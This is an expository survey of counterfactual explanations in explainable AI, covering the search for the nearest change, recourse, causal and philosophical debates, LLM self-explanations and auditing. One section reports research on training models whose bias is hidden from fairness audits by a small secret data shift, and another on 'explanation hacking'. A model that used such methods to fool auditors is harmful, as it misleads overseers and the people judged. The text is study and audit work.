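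### The definition and its three aims

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

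"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes that explanations should help a person understand a decision about her, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result from the current model. It argues that a company can meet all three aims without disclosing the model's internal logic, which is hard to explain to a layperson and which companies often want to keep secret.

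One counterfactual rarely serves every purpose, as the example of the applicant's age showed, so Wachter and colleagues often prefer several different counterfactuals to the single nearest one.

### Searching for the nearest change

Training adjusts a model's parameters while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by doing the reverse. They hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves:

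arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(xᵢ, x′)

- xᵢ is the person's actual data, here an income of 40, a debt of 20 and an age of 65.
- x′ is a candidate counterfactual, and "arg min" means the candidate that makes the expression smallest.
- f_w is the model, with its parameters w fixed.
- y′ is the output we want, here a score of 50.
- d is the distance between the actual data and the candidate.
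- λ sets how heavily the search penalises a candidate for missing the target.

In practice, the search starts with a low λ, finds the best candidate, and then raises λ until the model's output is close enough to the target. As a first choice of distance, they suggest:

d(xᵢ, x′) = Σₖ |xᵢₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, the bank finds how far each applicant's value is from the feature's median, then takes the median of those distances. Dividing by MADₖ puts features measured in pounds and years on a common scale.

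Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 for all three features. The applicant needs 20 more points, and she could get them by changing any one feature:

| Single change | New score | Distance, every feature scaled by 10 | Distance, income scaled by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Debt down by 20 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Age down by 6.67 years | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With equal scales, the nearest counterfactual is that she is 6.67 years younger. Combining changes doesn't shorten the distance, because one unit of distance adds 30 points through age but only 20 through income and 10 through debt. As λ rises, the best candidate approaches this counterfactual, scoring 48.3 when λ is 0.01 and 49.8 when λ is 0.1.

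If incomes varied more among the bank's applicants, so that income's scale was 20, the nearest counterfactual would be one where the applicant earns more. The explanation would no longer mention her age, even though neither she nor the model had changed.

The nearest counterfactual also depends on how the distance is calculated. If the bank squared each scaled difference before adding them up, the nearest counterfactual (with equal scales) would be that she earns £2,900 more, owes £1,400 less and is 4.3 years younger. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because they tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to understand.

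They show how badly a careless choice of distance measure can turn out, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student's grade average had to go from 2.7 to 8.4, and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. When they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the new grade averages were 2.9 and 3.5.

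The counterfactuals also changed Black students' race to White, but never White students' race to Black. This is evidence that the network's predictions for those Black students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depended on. Likewise, the bank can't cite "Had you earned £10,000 more" as proof that it ignored the applicant's age.

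A counterfactual must also be something that could exist, however close it is to the original input. The same kind of search can find changes to a photograph that people barely notice but that completely change the label an image classifier gives it. Wachter and colleagues think researchers need a better description of what real images look like before they can rely on counterfactuals to explain image models.

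### Possible worlds, interventions and backtracking

The idea of a nearest change comes from the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, which Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) summarise in *From What Ifs to Insights*, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B is true in the closest possible world where A is true. To apply this to the applicant, we have to decide what else would be different in a world where she earns £50,000. There are at least three ways to do it:

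- Lewis keeps history as it was for as long as possible, and then allows a "miracle", a small breach of the laws of nature that leads to her earning £50,000.
- The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable depends on others and on background factors. To suppose that she earns £50,000, we replace the equation for income with that figure, keep her background factors, and recalculate everything that income affects.
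- A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background factors instead. Perhaps she would have trained for a different profession, in which case she might also have more debt.

Wachter and colleagues consider their approach closer to Pearl's than to Lewis's, but it needs no causal model. The bank changes the income field, leaves the other fields alone, and runs the model again. This shows what the model would have done with a different file, but not what else in the applicant's life would be different if she earned more.

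de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, match Pearl's interventions with advice about what to do, and backtracking with diagnosis of what would have had to be different. They find ordinary backtracking too permissive, because any background factor can vary, including ones that have nothing to do with the question. Their version lets the analyst choose which factors may change. For our applicant, an analyst could allow a different career but hold her date of birth fixed. The analyst also has to decide which alternative careers are plausible, and the available data usually can't settle that.

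### When she follows the advice

Recourse means changes a person could make to obtain a different decision from the same model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two questions that the word can cover. For a rejected loan applicant, these are what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have produced that profile. The vast majority of the more than fifty methods it reviews answer only the first question.

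Suppose the applicant takes "Had you earned £10,000 more" as advice. If she gets the raise in a year, she will be 66, and her score will be 100 − 20 − 33 = 47. If she gets it at once but has to borrow £5,000 for training, her score will be 100 − 25 − 30 = 45. The bank would refuse her in both cases, although its counterfactual was true.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that such advice depends on:

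- Each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. In their example, a lender considers income and length of employment. Someone who moves to a better-paid job raises the first but resets the second, and may still be refused. Someone who waits for a raise improves both, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.
- The training data can show how changes in different features compare. Our distances treat a £10,000 raise as equal to a £10,000 cut in debt, but one may be much harder for her than the other.
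- The explanation can ignore decisions in other parts of a person's life. Clearing her debt might use up the deposit she needs to rent a flat.
- The model is stable over time, monotonic (more of a good thing never hurts) and limited to two outcomes. If the bank raised its threshold to 55 while she looked for a better job, an income of £50,000 would no longer be enough.

In both of the applicant's failures, one action changed two features, which violates the first assumption. The bank could have foreseen the first failure without knowing anything about her plans. Each year she waits lowers her score by three points, so her income has to rise by £1,500 a year to keep her score at 30.

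Offering more counterfactuals would give her more options, but Barocas and colleagues warn that a company that offers enough of them will eventually reveal its model. In the loan case, if she knows that the rule is linear and that 10 more in income, 20 less in debt or 6.67 fewer years would each have been just enough, she can work out that the weights on income, debt and years are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3.

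### Recommending actions instead of feature values

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest profile. They minimise:

cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's actual data, A is a set of actions, h is the model's decision, and x_A is the person's data after the actions and all their consequences. The actions are interventions in Pearl's sense.

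In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one feature changes, he needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in his position save 30% of their salary. The method then works in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer his background factors. Thirty per cent of his salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of his savings must come from something else.
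2. Action: raise his salary to $85,000.
3. Prediction: recalculate his savings, which become 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

His new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The simple counterfactual asked for $25,000.

For our applicant, the consequences have the opposite effect. If she takes a year-long course and borrows £5,000 to pay for it, she will be 66 and owe £25,000 when she finishes. She will then need an income of £54,000 to score 50.

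Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, the actions recommended by the usual approach required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

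If the causal model is right, the causal search can't choose actions that cost more than the other method's successful ones, because it can choose those same actions whenever they are feasible. The size of the saving depends on how the researchers defined cost and on equations they fitted to the data themselves.

Getting the causal model right is the hard part. The method requires knowing which features affect which others, by how much, and that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. The survey by Karimi and colleagues notes that observational data alone can't identify such a model, so the bank would need experiments or outside knowledge. Some of that knowledge is obvious, such as the fact that everyone gets a year older each year. But to predict how a course would affect this applicant's income, the bank would have to know a lot about her and the job market.

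### Guarantees that no method can combine

Better causal knowledge would not remove every limit. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that people might want from a method for generating counterfactuals, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Two of these are easy to see in terms of the loan. No method can do all of the following for every model and every person:

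- always give an answer, cite only values the person actually has, and guarantee that replacing those values with any others will change the decision;
- always give an answer, cite only values the person doesn't have, and guarantee that everyone with those values gets a different decision.

The applicant's case shows why the first combination fails. The bank would also refuse her at £41,000, so she was not refused simply because she earns £40,000. The same is true of her debt, her age and any combination of the three, because each can change slightly or for the worse without reversing the decision. A method that required this guarantee could not produce an explanation for her.

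"Had you earned £50,000" doesn't meet the second guarantee, because someone under 55 who earns £50,000 but owes £60,000 scores only 40. To guarantee approval for everyone, the bank would have to specify debt and age as well. For some models and some people, no such guarantee exists.

Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual from the possible combinations. They prove that every method that picks the nearest change by distance produces the least demanding type. This type guarantees only that the decision would change for this person if the listed features changed and nothing else did, so the guarantee no longer applied to the applicant once her age changed to 66.

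They suggest that people would find the first kind of explanation more useful when it exists, because it is shorter and covers every alternative value. It will rarely exist for credit scores, since most refused applicants could earn slightly more or less and still be refused.

### Language models that write their own counterfactuals

A language model can write a counterfactual when asked, without running a search. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such counterfactuals are valid (the model does change its answer) and minimal (no smaller change would have worked). Seven models made predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual.

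When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models usually gave valid but extreme ones. OpenAI's o3's counterfactuals were always valid, but when it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. A bank making the same errors might tell our applicant that she would be approved if she earned £500,000, which is true but useless to her, or £41,000, which is false.

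When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals failed every time, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main cause of these failures. Arithmetic was not the main cause either, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers, but prompting it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

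Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report better results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short descriptions just enough to change the models' own classifications. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

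These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. They also found that when a model was asked to list the important words first, its edits usually matched human judgements better but were not reliably more likely to change the model's answer, so an edit can seem like a good explanation to people and still be a poor one.

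Checking such a counterfactual takes only one run of the model. Suppose a language model refused our applicant and generated the explanation that it would approve her at £90,000, and a run at that income confirmed this. If raising her income never turns an approval into a refusal, the bank could find the lowest sufficient income to the nearest £1,000 in about six more runs, by repeatedly halving the range between £40,000 and £90,000.

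### Using counterfactuals to test other explanations

Anyone with access to a model can check a counterfactual, so researchers also use counterfactuals to score other kinds of explanation. A good explanation of the bank's decision should help a reader guess what the bank would decide about a slightly different applicant. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor sees the original case, the model's answer and an altered case, and guesses the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

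Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a score:

Gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.3.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. This is consistent with the 2025 tests, because a model may be able to identify low income as a factor against someone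 without being able to identify exactly how much income would have been enough.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

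A bare list of the model's answers to every nearby case would have a gain of 1 without giving any reasons, so Mayne and colleagues go too far when they call an explanation with that score perfectly faithful. A low score is more informative, since it shows that the explanation didn't help this predictor with these cases.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to tools that read a model's internal activity. They built an automated system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures what changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

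The researchers then asked another model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. This model saw the conversation, either alone or with access to one of three tools: a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

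This supports the earlier warning that such descriptions can identify what is in an activation without explaining what it does. It isn't evidence against interpretability methods that intervene on the model, because the researchers excluded those.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of these experiments, and the models became better at predicting which edits would change their own answers. The improvement carried over to prompts from a different source and to a separate test with planted hints. This result supports a 2025 suggestion by Mayne and colleagues that models are poor at predicting themselves because nothing in their training rewards it.

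## Whether a counterfactual counts as an explanation

The bank can confirm with one run of its model that it would have approved the applicant had she earned £10,000 more. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this true counterfactual explains the refusal. Some think it does only if a general rule comes with it, and others think it is advice rather than an explanation.

### The argument from difference-making

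The case for counterfactuals starts from the idea that explaining a result means showing what it depends on. For the applicant, the argument goes like this:

1. To explain why something happened is to identify something that made a difference to it.
2. "Had you earned £10,000 more, we would have approved the loan" identifies such a thing, because her income made a difference to the decision.
3. The counterfactual therefore explains the refusal, at least in part.

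The opening premise comes from James Woodward's work on causation. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, describes Woodward's account as the most popular one among philosophers of science. One attraction is that it gets the direction of an explanation right. Anyone who knows the applicant's score, income and age can calculate her debt, since 80 − 30 − 30 = 20. But her score doesn't explain her debt, because changing her debt would change her score and not the other way around.

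The next premise is hard to dispute for an AI model, since anyone with access can change the input and see what happens to the output. Critics mostly argue that identifying one thing that made a difference is not enough to explain the output.

### Whether one case is enough

Woodward himself asks for more than a single counterfactual. On his definition, an explanation includes a generalisation about how changes in one thing go with changes in another. Buijsman adapts this to a model b:

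G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, where b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

- X₁ is the actual input, and X₂ is another input that produces a different output.
- G is the generalisation, a rule for predicting the model's output.
- ε is the amount of error we are willing to accept.

For the applicant, G could be "We lend to 65-year-olds who owe £20,000 if they earn at least £50,000." This rule correctly predicts a refusal at £40,000 and an approval at £50,000. The counterfactual alone covers the same two incomes but doesn't include a rule.

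Buijsman argues that a bare counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "A slower ball would not have broken it" sounds like an explanation because we know that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it. Someone who doesn't know that the ball would have dropped learns almost nothing from this second counterfactual.

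People can also infer the wrong rule. If the loan were part of a subsidised scheme that excluded anyone earning over £52,000, the bank's counterfactual would still be true, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that £60,000 would be even better. Specialists make such mistakes too. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) describes Sara, a 25-year-old who would have got a loan if she had been six years younger. Baron takes this to mean that she was too young, but it suggests she was too old.

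*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both counterfactual cases and a causal equation that supports them. The bank could supply its rule as the equation. Few models have an equation that short, so most companies would have to supply an approximation.

Buijsman also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a system that gave advice about insulin doses. People who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the factor that mattered or predicting the system's advice than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice.

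But these rules were themselves counterfactuals. For example, one said that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. The experiment therefore supports using counterfactuals that cover a range of values rather than those that describe a single case. The bank could make the same improvement by telling the applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned *at least* £50,000.

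That would satisfy Woodward's definition, which requires only an approximate generalisation that covers at least one alternative with a different result. Buijsman adds that an explanation gets deeper as its generalisation becomes more accurate or covers more cases. The bank's full rule, which holds for everyone, is therefore a deeper explanation than "at least £50,000", which holds only for people with the applicant's age and debt.

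### Whether the dependence has to be causal

Some true counterfactuals don't describe causes. If you had not written the letter "a", you would not have written the word "party", but writing the letter didn't cause you to write the word. Baron therefore wants a guarantee that the counterfactuals people receive contain information about causes.

Baron's test also comes from Woodward. A feature causes the output if some change to that feature, with the others held fixed, changes the output. The applicant's income, debt and age all pass. If a counterfactual changes several features at once, Baron treats the group as a single cause and each feature as part of it. (Baron prefers this approach to David Lewis's theory of causation, although Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, have since shown that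 Lewis-style counterfactuals are enough to define what caused a particular event.)

Baron concludes that counterfactual methods always provide some genuine causal information but can't guarantee all of it. The first claim needs a qualification, because a true counterfactual can include an irrelevant feature. A bank that ignores postcodes could truthfully tell a rejected applicant, "Had you earned £10,000 more and lived at another postcode, we would have approved you." Baron's definition would then make her postcode part of a cause. A search for the smallest change would normally leave the postcode out, because including it makes the change larger without raising her score. But the same search can also leave out real causes, such as a feature that reverses the decision only when it changes a lot.

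Baron proposes giving people two lists. One would contain every feature that caused the decision, alone or in combination, so that people could decide whether to contest it. The other would contain practical counterfactuals. Our applicant would learn from the first list that her age was a cause, but not that it took thirty points off her score. Baron acknowledges that the first list may be impossible to compute for larger models. Twenty features can form more than a million groups, and the bank would have to try many values for each.

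Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that the demand for causes is a mistake, because a model is a mathematical object, like a function, and only the computer that runs it has causes and effects. Buijsman still thinks that outputs depend on inputs and that explanations should describe this dependence.

The difference matters when the software has a fault. Suppose the bank's program has the birthday error described earlier and counts the applicant as 66. Even with an income of £50,000, she would score only 47, and the program would still refuse her. The counterfactual "Had you earned £10,000 more" would then be true of the bank's rule but false of the program. Since the program made the decision, she needs an explanation of what it did.

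### Explanation or advice

"Had you earned £10,000 more" leaves out the applicant's age, which lowered her score more than anything else. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) discuss a very similar case, in which a 65-year-old would have got a loan if five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. They stipulate that age had the most weight in the decision. In their view, the counterfactual about age helps the person understand the refusal, while the one about money is useful advice that hides the main reason. They follow Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, who argued in an earlier paper that such statements are recommendations, not explanations.

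Sullivan and Kasirzadeh contrast two views about what people should receive:

- Recourse-first: it is ethically better to give people counterfactuals they can act on.
- Understanding-first: it is ethically better to give people explanations that help them understand the decision.

The main argument for the recourse-first view is that people need to plan their lives, and practical advice helps them do it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who defend the understanding-first view, reply that people can also plan better when they know which options are closed to them. If our applicant knew about the age penalty, she might try another lender instead of spending a year working towards a raise while her score fell by another three points.

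The counterfactual about income tells her that her income mattered, which arguably helps her understand the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that real understanding requires knowing the core reasons. The moon's gravity slightly affects how an apple falls, but someone who knew only about the moon would not understand why it fell.

This comparison understates the importance of income. The moon makes almost no difference to the apple, whereas another £10,000 would have reversed the bank's decision, so the counterfactual about income is better described as an incomplete explanation than as no explanation.

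Core reasons are also hard to identify. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't offer a method, and their suggestions for future research have problems. One suggestion is to use the nearest change, but the applicant's nearest change switched from age to income when the scale for income doubled. Another is to look for features that appear in many people's counterfactuals. If most of the bank's applicants are under 55, this would hide the age penalty from the people it affects. Which factor is largest also depends on whom we compare the applicant with. It is age if we choose the younger man whom the bank approved, but income if we choose the 65-year-old who earns £60,000.

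Researchers also draw the line between explanation and advice in different places. Karimi and colleagues call a statement about the profile that would have led to a loan a "contrastive explanation", and a statement about the actions that would produce that profile a "consequential recommendation". *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) draws the same line. On this view, "Had you earned £10,000 more" is an explanation, and "Ask for a raise" is a recommendation. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would count both as recommendations, because neither mentions the main reason for the decision.

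Explaining a decision and advising someone how to change it can overlap, because the advice works only if it reflects what the decision depends on. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) treats explanations that guide action as a kind of causal explanation. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) defends leaving things out of recommendations because people need advice that fits their circumstances. But it warns that such recommendations are unsuitable for someone who wants to contest or audit a decision.

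Sullivan and Kasirzadeh do not object to companies offering advice as long as they also explain the decision. A company could do both for our applicant by saying, "Your age lowered your score by 30 points. At your age and with your debt, you would have needed an income of at least £50,000."

### Picking the convenient counterfactual

A complex model can have thousands of true counterfactuals for a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for searching through them until a suitable one turns up. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company could use explanation hacking to hide bias, or to give different people conflicting explanations, without saying anything false.

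Baron describes a more systematic version, in which Alex suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank designed its distance measure so that a change of race always counts as bigger than a change in income, savings or debt. Its search therefore leaves out race whenever another change would reverse the decision, and the bank can truthfully say that it always reports the nearest counterfactual.

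Feature attributions have this problem too, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it is probably unique to counterfactual methods. Our applicant's bank could choose another 65-year-old as the reference case, and her age would then get an attribution of zero.

They recommend that developers of counterfactual methods "pre-register" their assumptions and values, including how they will choose between conflicting counterfactuals, and then keep to that method even when a user dislikes the result. This would stop a bank from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but Alex's bank, which rigged its distance measure in advance, would be stopped only if an auditor examined the measure and understood its effect.

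Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want researchers to move away from tools that let people explore counterfactuals in real time, because users can keep going until they find one they like. But that freedom helps someone contesting a decision. If our applicant could enter different ages, she would soon discover that the bank would have approved her at 58.

### Models trained to mislead

A company can also manipulate the model instead of the choice of counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes an auditor who checks whether a model treats two groups fairly by measuring, for each group, the average distance between rejected people's data and their nearest counterfactuals. If the distances are similar, both groups seem to need about the same effort to get a better result.

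A dishonest owner could train a model to pass this test while secretly favouring one group. The owner trains the model together with a small, fixed change to the data. The search gives the two groups similar results when the auditor runs it on people's real data, but it finds much easier options for the favoured group when the owner first adds the change to that group's data. In one illustration, the change was half a year added to or taken off men's ages.

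This works because many search methods take small steps that improve the result and stop when no small step helps, so they can miss a better result nearby. The owner trains the model so that the auditor's search will stop before it reaches the better result.

Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on two data sets. One had 99 features of US communities, and the models predicted whether each community would have violent crime. The other described German loan applicants, and the searches used seven of its features. The attack worked best on the community data with the method of Slack and colleagues' main target, the original search by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell:

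| Communities with a prediction of violent crime | Average distance to the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Majority-Black | 35.7 |
| Other | 35.3 |
| Other, after the hidden change | 1.8 |

The hidden change made a better prediction about 20 times easier to get, compared with 1.8 to 4.5 times easier in the other seven tests. The model in the table was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model, so its accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation. Some of the other manipulated models lost up to about three percentage points of accuracy.

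The counterfactuals the auditor saw were still true, since those changes would have altered the model's output. The auditor wrongly assumed that no smaller change would have worked. The attack is therefore a reason to distrust the search that found them, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals can't explain decisions.

Slack and colleagues reduced the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2 by adding random noise to the search's starting point, although the manipulated model's accuracy also fell, to 75.3%. Using fewer features or a smaller model also weakened the attack. Feature attributions would not be a safe alternative, because earlier research found ways to hide a model's bias from SHAP as well.

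### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A photograph with tiny changes that fool an image model is an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding one is mathematically the same as finding a counterfactual explanation, since both involve finding the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output. They ask why the result seems to explain a loan decision but only makes an image model more puzzling.

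Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples come from poor distance measures, which spread small changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel can also fool an image model. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that the altered images are unrealistic, but some adversarial images still fool a model after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

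Browne and Swift think the difference is meaning. People know what income is and why a bank might care about it, but a single pixel means nothing to them. They conclude that explaining image models properly requires finding meaningful units inside them.

Meaningful terms help a counterfactual explain a decision, but they aren't enough. Suppose a fault made the bank's model approve anyone whose income in pounds ended in 7. The applicant's nearest counterfactual would be "Had you earned £39,997". She would understand the statement but still be baffled, because she would not know the general rule. Buijsman gives a real example in which an image model labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got the label right when the shovel was red or blue. This makes sense to anyone who suspects that the model associates yellow with bananas. In both cases, the counterfactual is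 correct, and it seems strange because the model's behaviour is strange.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ in how strictly the altered input must stay close to the original and in how they relate to the correct answer. Only an adversarial example has to make the model wrong. Whether the model is wrong is easy to check for a photograph of a dragonfly, but harder for a loan, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

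In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also proved limits on how far apart the methods' results can be, and tested those limits on real data. Counterfactuals can still be useful as explanations when the same calculation produces adversarial examples, because someone who wants to understand a model and someone who wants to fool it may both need to know what would change its output.

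### Changing race or sex "with all else equal"

Some counterfactuals may not have a clear meaning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses a woman called Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected. "If Nora's income had been $60,000, she would have got the loan" is easy to understand, but "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" may be less clear, because we have to imagine someone exactly like Nora except for her race.

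Whether we can do this depends on what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three views:

- Biological: race is a set of inherited physical traits. Scientists and philosophers have heavily criticised this view.
- Sceptical: races don't exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social: history, power and the way people treat one another create racial categories.

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that only the biological view of race clearly allows us to change Nora's race and keep everything else the same. On the social view, her race is tied to her family's history and to how other people have treated her, which may also have affected her education, her income and where she lives. Someone without that history and treatment would differ from Nora in more than one detail. They think similar arguments apply to gender.

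Supporters of counterfactuals about race suggest changing only how others perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what they are perceiving either.

They also doubt that we can say which imaginary world is most similar to ours. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world after a nuclear war is very different from ours, so by a simple measure of similarity, a world where Nixon pressed the button and nothing happened might be closer to ours. Lewis proposed rules for such cases, but they concern laws of nature and physical events, and it is unclear how to apply them to race.

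This is a serious problem for claims about Nora, but less so for claims about the model. If the application form has a field for race, anyone with access to the model can change the entry and run it again. "If the form had said 'White', the model would have approved the loan" has a clear meaning whatever race is and, if true, would be strong evidence of discrimination.

The opposite result would prove much less, because changing the race field only tests whether a model uses that field directly. The test can't show whether other inputs carry the effects of racial inequality into the decision, or what would have happened to Nora if she had been White. The American health-care algorithm, for example, didn't use race as an input, yet Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

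### How people use counterfactuals

IPMU's *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (2024), a summary of a conference talk, reports that people's preferences for counterfactuals don't fully match how accurately they can predict an AI system's decisions. Psychologists have also compared counterfactuals with causal explanations such as "We refused you because your income was too low". People tend to draw different conclusions from the two kinds of explanation, which also differ in how satisfying people find them and how much they help people understand a system's decisions. A company that chooses its explanations by asking customers which they prefer may therefore choose the less informative kind.

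Decision-makers may have no use for counterfactuals. Yacoby, Green and colleagues, in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), interviewed eight sitting judges from two US states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. It scores defendants on nine factors, including age, pending charges and past failures to appear in court, and the scores lead to a recommendation.

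The judges thought aloud while deciding what to do with fictional but realistic defendants. They first saw each defendant's details and the tool's recommendation. Then they saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

At first, all eight judges thought the changes were new facts. One saw a counterfactual with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant's record had changed. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of them could explain what a counterfactual was, but they still responded in the same way.

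Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would decide if the defendant had a different past.

The misunderstanding could do harm if a judge detained someone because of an imaginary conviction. But once the judges understood the counterfactuals, it was reasonable for them not to change their decisions automatically, because the counterfactuals explained the tool's recommendation, not what should happen to the defendant. Several of the judges already gave more weight to the charges and the defendant's record than to the tool's scores.

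The study was small, and the judges completed an average of only 4.4 cases each. One judge did say that a counterfactual would matter if changing a single factor moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring. This judge would then want to know why the tool was so sensitive, and might reconsider the original decision.

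## Which errors each kind of explanation reveals

People who ask for an explanation often want to know whether the decision was a mistake. Researchers can test which explanations reveal mistakes by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the explanation helps anyone find it. They might mislabel some of the model's training data, or train a language model to favour one country's interests.

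### Four planted bugs

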